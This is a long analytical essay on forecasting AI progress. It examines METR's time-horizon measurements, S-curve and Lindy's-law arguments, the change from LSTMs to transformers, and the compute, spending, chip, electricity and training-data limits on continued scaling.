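On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted success curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed older ones less (METR, 2026). The corrected horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours and 59 minutes.

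That number is less exact than it looks. Without the tasks that METR had made public, the horizon falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes. It also falls, to 9 hours, if METR counts every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass, even though this improves the model's score. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the formula can fit these failures only with a shallower curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

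Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at one hour a year earlier, so the low end implies a doubling time of about five months and the high end about two. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

The main problem is a shortage of hard tasks. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, but only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and people had completed and timed only 5 of those. METR (2026) already described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated in a progress report for February 2026. Since 8 May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

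Errors in METR's estimates of task length affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. If METR overestimates the length of every task by the same factor, every point on the logarithmic chart moves up by the same amount and the slope doesn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. One plausible systematic error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling times by as much as 10%. If that factor grew with task length, the slope would still change. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the reanalysis couldn't test.

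Newer measurements show no sign of progress slowing. The writer Dror Poleg reports that a later METR fit, using 26 models up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 188 days over all years and about 129 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), published on 20 November 2026, presented METR's next round of evaluations, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, though models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

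Evidence from inside AI companies is harder to compare. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks worth two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks worth four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a modest success rate of 23% more than doubled in seven months.

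Ramez Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looks at an 80% success rate instead, and finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is also a short window, but his comparison is a good reason not to assume that a doubling time measured on tidy tasks holds for ordinary research.

The same difficulty affects the claim that progress has recently sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the benchmark scores of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR also cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025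 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If it was, some of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

### An S-curve that had supposedly already bent

METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, it argues, tiny differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings). Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026. They fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as record-setters, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. In their fit, the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint appeared.

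They also offered an explanation. Starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, developers trained models explicitly to reason step by step before answering. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying model:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, b is the ability of the base model and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. The fitted numbers γ₁ and γ₂ set the sizes of the two contributions. In their preferred version, b and r are both S-curves. The base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026.

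Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflections grows exponentially at first, slows as its components level off one by one, and flattens after the last. In their account, gains from base models slowed and gains from reasoning replaced them, so total progress looked like one smooth exponential. Once reasoning levels off too, growth stops unless somebody finds another breakthrough of similar size, so the forecast depends on whether new methods keep replacing old ones.

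Their table of errors seems to favour S-curves heavily. It gives the mean squared difference between each curve and METR's horizons. The square root of that number is the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
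| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The bottom row is a reason to distrust the comparison. A model with two exponentials can reproduce METR's single exponential by making the reasoning term negligible, so it could not fit worse if both were fitted the same way. Yet its mean squared error is more than eight times as large. The curves differ because they were fitted to different targets. Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve to minimise the error shown in the table, and the two-technology models to match passes and fails on individual tasks. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon.

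They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also note that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it, that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, and that nobody has validated the assumption that the two technologies multiply. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

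Fitting raw times instead of their logarithms makes the result depend almost entirely on the last few models. A curve that misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, while a curve that gives GPT-3.5 ten times its real horizon of about 30 seconds adds only about 20. On a logarithmic scale, an error of a given percentage counts equally for every model. Exponential growth is a claim about ratios, so most of the evidence for it lies in the early models, which barely affect the raw fit.

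The S-curve therefore depends heavily on its last few points. On METR's old tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025. The horizon then doubled about every eight months up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, a little slower than the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, had a horizon of 289 minutes. If the series ends with that model instead, the doubling time is about four and a half months.

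The single S-curve also implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection, which here falls in June 2025. The horizons on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, which xAI released in July, so the value at the inflection was about 100 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 was already above that ceiling. METR had posted its result on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but the confidence interval started at 110 minutes and so couldn't rule the ceiling out. The result for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint, did rule it out. Even the low end of its later interval, 5.3 hours (318 minutes), is well above the ceiling. The new task collection gives some models higher scores, but raising the ceiling by 55%, the largest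 increase METR found for any model it retested, brings it to about 310 minutes, still slightly below that low end.

The two-technology model fits the data a little better, because it follows METR's exponential until about July 2026 before levelling off. But one doubling from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives just under six hours for June 2026, and METR's central estimate had already reached twelve hours by February. The predicted plateau also doesn't fit the exponential growth METR reported in November, unless some new method counts as the next breakthrough.

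Ge and colleagues were still right that a good fit to the past is weak evidence about the future. METR's straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons (R² = 0.98), but it would fit almost as well if the horizons were following an S-curve and were still far below its ceiling.

### Predicting the bend too early

The failed fit became the main example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply by the blogger Scott Alexander in May 2026. "Sigmoid" is another word for S-curve. Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually becomes one, but objects to treating this as a reason to expect the bend now. In a mock hall of fame for this mistake, he ranks the preprint first, the official solar power forecasts behind Piper's "IEA game" second, and United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates third. The UN projections repeatedly predicted that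 the fall would slow sooner than it did.

These examples show that experts can wrongly predict many times in a row that a trend is about to bend. They don't show how often trends continue, because Alexander chose only cases where experts made this mistake. Examples of the opposite mistake, expecting a trend to continue when it is about to bend, are also easy to find. Anyone who extended Spain's economic growth from before 2008 would have been wrong for most of the following decade. Alexander himself mentions the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour.

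His main advice is to understand what produces the trend. Epidemiologists can forecast the peak of an epidemic because they know how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. Nobody understands AI progress that well, so for people who reject the detailed models, he suggests defaulting to Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown cause will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, seven years before he wrote, and so expects it to last about seven more. He puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%.

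### Where the 22% comes from

The figure is correct if one accepts the rule. Suppose that a trend will last T years in total and that we happen to look at it at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life already over is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If its age is a, this fraction is a/T. The trend lasts more than s further years only if T is greater than a + s, which means that the fraction is less than a/(a + s). Since every fraction is equally likely, the chance of that is

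P(more than s further years) = a / (a + s)

With a = 7 and s = 2, the trend has a 7/9 (78%) chance of lasting more than two further years and a 22% chance of ending sooner. With s = 7, the chance of lasting longer is one half, so the median remaining lifetime is seven years. Alexander also calls seven years the average, but the average is infinite under this formula because very long lifetimes are likely enough to raise it without limit.

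The derivation assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment and know nothing else about it. Neither assumption quite holds for AI. The moment is not random, because people write essays about a trend when it is steep and widely discussed. We also know something about what drives the trend, including how much companies spend on computers and how much electricity those computers use.

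The start date is another free choice, and it changes the answer a lot. These are the results for a reader in May 2026:

| Start of the trend | Age | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when OpenAI's record of the largest training runs begins | 14 years | 12.5% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% |
| January 2024, the start of METR's fastest window | 28 months | 46% |
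| September 2024, the release of o1-preview | 20 months | 55% |

Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary starting point. The rule gives a better than even chance that the trend ends within two years if it began with reasoning models, but a one in eight chance if it began in 2012. This is Bergal's problem again, because the rule works only after someone decides which stretch of history counts as one trend.

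Alexander also argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some alarming level should either present a model of what will stop it or explain why Lindy's law doesn't apply. That is a fair demand on someone who predicts a plateau, but less fair to a critic who merely denies that the chart proves AGI is near, since this critic hasn't predicted anything. Lindy's law doesn't give believers certainty either. Even with a 2019 start, the trend has a 7/12, or 58%, chance of lasting another five years, and whether five years would be enough depends on how long a horizon AGI requires.

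Looking for actual obstacles to progress is a better use of evidence than fitting any of these curves, though it is hard to do in public. During 11 weeks of work on Anthropic, METR looked for limits in algorithms, computing power and data. It saw no evidence of a major one that would stop progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae. But METR changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the work and had little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

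## Whether a trend survives a change of method

A trend can continue after its method stops improving only if someone finds a replacement in time. The first half of premise 3 assumes that people will keep finding replacements. The trend from the LSTMs of 2016 to GPT-3 already includes one, the transformer, and later experiments give a rough idea of how LSTMs would have progressed without it.

### The LSTM had a scaling law too

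Some people believe that language models improved predictably with scale only after the switch to transformers. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found otherwise. They trained LSTMs on between 0.1% and 40% of the One Billion Word dataset and searched for the best model size at each step. The loss L followed a power law in the amount of text D:

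L ∝ D^(−0.0656)

Ten times as much text lowers the loss by 14%. Halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much.

Hestness and colleagues also trained recurrent highway networks, which read text one step at a time like LSTMs but have a different internal structure, and found almost exactly the same exponent. Doubling the LSTM's depth from two layers to four made it about 1.5% less accurate but didn't change the exponent. They saw the same pattern in image and speech recognition, where better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. If every change of architecture worked like this, a new method would bring a one-off gain and the trend would then continue at its old slope.

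The transformer seems to have changed the slope as well. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers trained on the same web pages, in passages of 1,024 tokens. At equal size, the LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on the later ones. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) had already found that a standard LSTM of any size makes effective use of only about 200 tokens of context, so a bigger one would have gained little from the rest of the passage. GPT-3's few-shot prompts, which could run to 2,048 tokens, rely on information from far back in the text, so a standard LSTM would probably have handled them poorly even if its loss had kept falling.

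Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much more compute an LSTM needs than a transformer to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much at a loss of 5.3, which is easy to reach, and 29 times as much at a loss of 4.4. They estimated the gap at about 77-fold for the compute levels of 2017. Extrapolating to the levels of 2023 gives a 352-fold gap from the switch from LSTMs to transformers alone, not counting later refinements of the transformer.

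This doesn't have to contradict the earlier result, because Hestness and colleagues compared only recurrent designs in language modelling. The larger numbers are uncertain because the biggest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth of GPT-3's number, and a small error in the slope becomes a large one when extrapolated to 2023 levels. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap.

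If the estimates are roughly right, someone who extrapolated the LSTM's line in 2016 would have been too pessimistic, because the line bent upwards when the method changed. They could not have known this from the LSTM data.

### One invention can look like steady progress

Forecasters usually treat better algorithms as a separate trend from bigger computers. Aschenbrenner, for example, adds half an order of magnitude a year for each. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about a third of an order of magnitude a year. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of this gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, and another 16% came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Most of the other innovations they examined each saved less than a third of the compute.

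Both of the large gains grow with compute. Much of the algorithmic progress that forecasters count after 2017 may therefore come from a 2017 invention whose benefits increased as compute grew. In that case, Aschenbrenner's two half-orders of magnitude, one for compute and one for algorithms, are not independent, and much of the algorithmic progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, which saves about half the compute of an ordinary transformer. If developers trained larger and larger models of this kind and invented nothing else, their algorithms would improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. A smooth trend in algorithmic progress is therefore poor evidence that developers are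 inventing new methods at a steady rate.

### Whether GPT-3 was ahead of the line

People who followed GPT-3's release disagree about whether it continued a trend or broke one. In an online debate in late 2021, a commenter posted a chart of progress on the Penn Treebank test that showed GPT-3 ahead of the trend line, but only by about one or two years of ordinary progress. The commenter called this a discontinuity, though not a very shocking one, and suggested that OpenAI had simply used a lot of compute before anyone else did.

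An error of one or two years is small in a forecast for 2060 but large for somebody who expects AGI within five years.

Branwen objected that Penn Treebank had nothing to do with why GPT-3 mattered. Nobody had predicted that a slightly lower loss would bring few-shot learning. He also argued that a trend line doesn't show why progress continued. Earlier Go programs had improved steadily using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game, and one can plot AlphaGo as the next point on their trend line. But programs that relied on tree search alone had stalled, and in 2021 they still couldn't match human champions. The trend continued because AlphaGo added neural networks. Branwen sees progress as a series of S-curves, one for each method, so it stops if no new method takes over when the last one levels off.

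The commenter replied that researchers do study how loss relates to abilities, and often find a smooth link. When Google had people rate whether a chatbot's answers were sensible and specific, the ratings rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. The commenter also found it suspicious that the abilities said to improve suddenly were always the ones that are hard to measure. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't address the point about Go, where the measure was playing strength and the old method still stalled.

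### Choosing the graph in advance

Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same debate. Christiano expects AI to improve fairly smoothly, and said that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky answered that being unsurprised afterwards isn't enough, because once people know which graph to draw, somebody can always draw a straight one. He credited Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, with clearly predicting them beforehand. He also thought that the important events were milestones and that smooth trends don't show when these will happen, just as nobody could have used steady growth in brain size to predict when humans would land on the moon.

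Christiano replied that he was willing to forecast benchmarks, revenue or the jobs AI would do, and asked Yudkowsky to name anything measurable that he expected to jump. If Yudkowsky could name nothing, Christiano saw no reason to think that the people expecting smooth progress were the ones failing to make predictions. He also complained that the exchange was unfair, because someone who keeps offering numbers will look worse in hindsight than someone who only says that surprises happen.

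Both complaints seem right to me as criticisms of the evidence from GPT-3, which neither man had turned into a scored forecast.

Before the new model appeared, a fair test would have to fix the measure, the years used to fit the line, and how far from the line counts as a break. Both sides would also have to give probabilities for many measures, not only those whose trends later turned out straight. GPT-3 can't serve as such a test after the fact. When Branwen asked for anyone who in 2018 had predicted GPT-3's abilities, the commenter could name nobody, but pointed out that this required a much more specific prediction than predicting its score.

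The test would need many questions because single surprises are weak evidence. In Christiano's example, he gives each of eight surprising events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12%. If none of them happens, the evidence favours Christiano by a factor of only (0.96/0.88)⁸, or about 2. If exactly one happens, it favours Yudkowsky by a factor of only 3 × (0.88/0.96)⁷, or about 1.6.

The two did agree to forecast one question, whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano settled on about 8%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about 2. Even this was not a clean test of trend extrapolation, since Christiano had said the forecast was hard to derive from a trend.

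### Human feedback and reasoning models

Developers have changed their methods at least twice since GPT-3. Around 2022 they began to train chatbots on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. In late 2024 developers began to release reasoning models.

Methods such as training on human feedback make a model more useful without making its original training more efficient, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. Their effect would therefore be missing from a chart of loss against compute, but would appear as a sharp turn in a chart of how many people use language models. Christiano partly foresaw this change in 2021, when he expected powerful systems to learn mostly by imitating people and then to receive a much smaller amount of training on feedback.

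Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using ten times the compute in the original training would have, though the models cost much more to run. They also report that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so a tenfold gain equals about 20 months of growth. That is similar to GPT-3's lead of one or two years on Penn Treebank.

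METR's time horizons give another rough check. Starting from GPT-4's 4 minutes in March 2023, the long-run doubling time of 196 days gives about 130 minutes for the best model of November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes, eight or nine months ahead of the trend. This lead should have stayed about the same if reasoning had brought a one-off gain, and grown if reasoning had made the trend steeper. By February 2026, the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than 13 months ahead. But the confidence interval for that lead runs from six months to well over two years, so the results for these two models are not enough to tell which happened. A third possibility, from the model of Ge and colleagues, is that reasoning took over as gains from base models slowed.

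### The view that AGI needs a new paradigm

Some critics accept that methods have changed before but think the next change has to be much bigger. They expect AGI to need a new paradigm, a basic approach different from large language models (LLMs) such as GPT-3. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not LLMs, according to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

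Thane Ruthenis gives a detailed version in *A Bear Case* (March 2025). Ruthenis expects LLMs to keep improving, but in ways that have less and less to do with general intelligence. Ruthenis predicts that training on problems with checkable answers will make them reliable at particular tasks, but that they will fail outside those tasks. Somebody will then find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, which could be a small change to LLMs or something completely new. Ruthenis guesses that the missing insights will take 5 to 15 years and expects the result to be catastrophic. The essay makes an exception for mathematics, and Ruthenis writes that if LLMs solve it, the other predictions may no longer hold.

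Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AGI, is more confident that LLMs will never reach AGI. His test is whether an AI could found a company and build it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. Groups of people can do this, so some learning algorithm can, and he thinks the human cortex runs one that nobody has yet worked out. Because Kaplan and colleagues found different scaling curves for LSTMs and transformers, Byrnes sees no reason why today's curves should apply to the paradigm after LLMs. He expects that paradigm to need about a thousandth of the training compute that developers used for LLMs in 2022. If he is right, extending the LLM trend is almost useless for predicting when AGI will arrive, and AGI could come with very little warning.

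One reply to Byrnes is that several newer architectures, including an updated LSTM, match the transformer without clearly beating it. This could mean that most of the gains come from scale and that architecture matters less than he thinks. It could also mean that all these designs share a limit that a very different approach would avoid.

Ruthenis argued that AGI won't come from improving LLMs, just as the aeroplane didn't come from improving carriages. A reader answered that performance often rises smoothly even when the technology behind it changes, and gave the example of early cars, which were only a little better than horses. Ruthenis found this plausible and suggested that it happens because a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one, and people adopt it at about the time it becomes slightly better.

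A chart of the best results can look smooth across a change of method because a new method appears on it only once it beats the record, often by a small margin. The chart leaves out the new method's years of poor results. But this explains only cases where a replacement arrived, and gives no reason to expect another one before the current method stalls.

### How long a new paradigm might take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander argues that even if critics are right that AGI needs an advance as big as the transformer, that advance could come soon. The transformer was nine years old at the time, so he uses Lindy's law to estimate a median wait of nine years for another advance of that size, and a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gives a 25% chance within five years.

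The arithmetic is right. After a nine-year wait, the chance that it ends within three more years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. After a 16-year wait, the chance reaches 25% after another 16/3 years, or about 5.3. Alexander doesn't mention that, after the nine-year wait, the same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer takes more than another 27 years.

Those are waits for the invention, and AGI could take longer. Developers took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. Alexander expects a shorter delay next time because most of those years went into scaling up, and the large computers now exist. AGI might also need more than one further advance. If it needs two, the chance of getting both within three years, under the same assumptions, is (3/12)², or about 6%.

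Alexander defends the rule by saying that advances tend to arrive at a roughly constant rate, because fields attract more researchers as the remaining ideas get harder to find. His list of landmarks doesn't show a constant rate. After neural networks in the 1950s, it includes multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The gaps since 1967 are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. If advances arrived at random at a constant average rate, a single gap would take up at least 43 of those 57 years only about 6% of the time.

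The shrinking gaps suggest, though only weakly, that the next advance will come sooner than Lindy's law predicts, and Alexander also expects this. The evidence is weak partly because the landmarks are not equally important. Alexander treats only deep learning and the transformer as paradigm-sized, and two events are too few to estimate a rate reliably. The list is also more detailed for recent years. For example, it omits the 1997 LSTM, which would split the 43-year gap into gaps of 30 and 13 years. Someone who wanted an evenly spaced series could probably find one, which is Yudkowsky's complaint about graphs.

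Alexander also argues that the timing of new paradigms may hardly matter. Companies have no reason to risk a new approach while LLMs still improve with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the ideas they already have, after which progress resumes at its previous rate.

The transformer is a poor precedent for such a quick search because its advantage was already about 8-fold at the smallest scale in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and grew from there. They warn that an important invention can look modest in small tests, or even worse than what it replaces, so a company with many candidates might not know which one to put through an expensive trial. It helps that companies can now afford much larger trials than in 2017. The transformer also doesn't support the claim about the rate, since it appears to have made progress faster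 than the LSTM's line implied. A future replacement could also speed up progress, or it could improve more slowly than LLMs did.

Alexander's argument is effective against people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new idea, since a 25% chance of that idea arriving within three years is too high to dismiss. The argument gives much less support to extrapolating from GPT-3 to AGI in a few years, because the same estimate leaves a 75% chance that the idea won't have arrived by then.

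## The compute, data and money behind the trend

Yearly progress is the gain from each increase in an input, such as training compute, multiplied by how fast that input grows, so progress slows when input growth slows, even if the method keeps working. The second half of premise 3 assumes that the growth will continue, which requires companies to keep finding more chips, electricity, text and money.

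### How much ten times the compute lowers the loss

Kaplan and colleagues measured how much transformers gain from extra compute, assuming plenty of text and the best division of compute between a larger model and longer training. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss L followed

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million. Later work agrees on the exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed the literature and found that nearly all studies get about 0.05 when they fit a formula of this kind.

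The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls the link between compute and error "a pretty bad scaling relationship". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers have already halved the error once by using a million times the compute. A second halving would take another millionfold increase, and he thinks a third is probably out of reach.

With this exponent, the speed of progress depends on how fast compute grows:

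| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly fall in loss | Years to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 7.7% | 8.6 |
| 3.3-fold | 5.8% | 11.6 |
| 2-fold | 3.4% | 20 |
| 1.4-fold | 1.7% | 41 |

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. If that growth slowed to twofold a year, the scaling law would still hold, but the loss would fall less than half as fast.

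The formula can't hold forever, because it lets the loss fall towards zero, and nobody can predict real text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual correction, L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. OpenAI fitted a formula of this form to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's own code. This is good evidence that loss can be extrapolated a long way, although *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the slope differs between experiments.

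Kaplan and colleagues' other formulas imply an earlier limit. In their recipe for efficient training, the amount of text grows with compute only as C^0.27. When text is scarce, the loss falls as the amount of text raised to the power −0.095. Together, these formulas mean that the loss can fall no faster than C^(−0.026), about half as fast as the main formula predicts, so they eventually contradict it.

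In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla scaling law, which added a floor below which a model's prediction error cannot fall. Under this law, model size and training text should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. A thousandfold increase in compute then needs about 32 times as much text, compared with six or seven times under the earlier scaling law.

### GPT-3's one-off jump in compute

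Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. GPT-2 took about 10²¹, based on a comparison in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* from the news site Transformer, so training compute rose roughly 300-fold in 15 months. The scaling law predicts that this increase would cut the loss by 25%, which matches the actual drop of about a quarter.

If compute had grown at its long-run rate of fivefold a year, it would have risen only 7.5-fold in those 15 months, and the loss would have fallen by about 10%. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 therefore came from compute growing faster than that. This supports the commenter who suggested that GPT-3 was ahead of the line because OpenAI used a lot of compute before anyone else did.

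OpenAI could make this jump because earlier language models had been cheap to train. GPT-3 used only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts GPT-3's training cost at about $5 million. Spending on language models was catching up with what companies already spent on other kinds of AI, which could happen only once.

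Branwen correctly argued in 2020 that budgets had room for another 100 to 1,000 times the compute. Each whole-number GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times the compute of the one before, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4. But Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent around $500 million training Grok 4 in 2025, a hundred times the cost of GPT-3. Two more hundredfold increases would raise the cost of a training run to $50 billion and then to $5 trillion.

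### Money, chips, power and text in 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on data centres and other capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion for the full year. Microsoft recently cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

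This growth can't last many more years. If spending kept rising by 84% a year, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030. Seven large American technology companies, including these four, had revenue of $645 billion in the third quarter, up 20.5% from a year earlier, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The 2030 figure is more than three times the seven companies' current annual revenue.

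Some of these companies already spend more than they bring in. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, down from plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. The four companies and the software firm Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. Investors are also less patient. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion in market value on 29 October, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

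Bank of America still expects spending to rise to as much as $1,163 billion in 2027. If that estimate covers the same companies, it implies growth of about 60%. Money for another year of fast growth therefore seems available, but more of it has to come from lenders.

The supply of chips is another limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of that capacity must rise by about half every year, which can't continue indefinitely.

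Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and that final training runs took only about 10% of its research compute. For now, OpenAI could make its largest run about ten times bigger without buying more chips, but it would have to give up the experiments that show what is worth training.

Data centres also need electricity and sites. Nautilus raised electricity as a limit in arguing against Aschenbrenner. Local opposition is a real obstacle, but so far a small one. It stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, companies have cancelled projects worth $85 billion, about an eighth of what the four largest spenders plan to spend in 2026 alone.

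Money can increase compute more easily than it can increase the supply of text. Under the Chinchilla law, fivefold yearly growth in compute requires the amount of training text to grow 2.2-fold a year, and people's writing doesn't grow that fast. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that natural text will run out around 2029, about when growth in budgets slows. It estimates that training compute will then grow three to four times more slowly than now, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. At that pace, scaling that took about six years following ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

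### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5

If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of its predecessors, its training would have taken about 10²⁷ operations. OpenAI hasn't published exact numbers, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, such as coding.

Developers train models in two stages. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and post-training shapes how it uses what it has learned. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. This changed with reasoning models, which developers train using reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, such as math problems with checkable answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

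These post-training methods improve a model about as much as ten times the pre-training compute would. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training can use them to cut its pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and still get the same result. OpenAI could have applied the methods to GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, practice problems and time, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

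GPT-5's smaller training run is therefore weak evidence that pre-training had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models from Meta to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this trend predicted. Developers moved money out of pre-training because they could get larger gains elsewhere for less.

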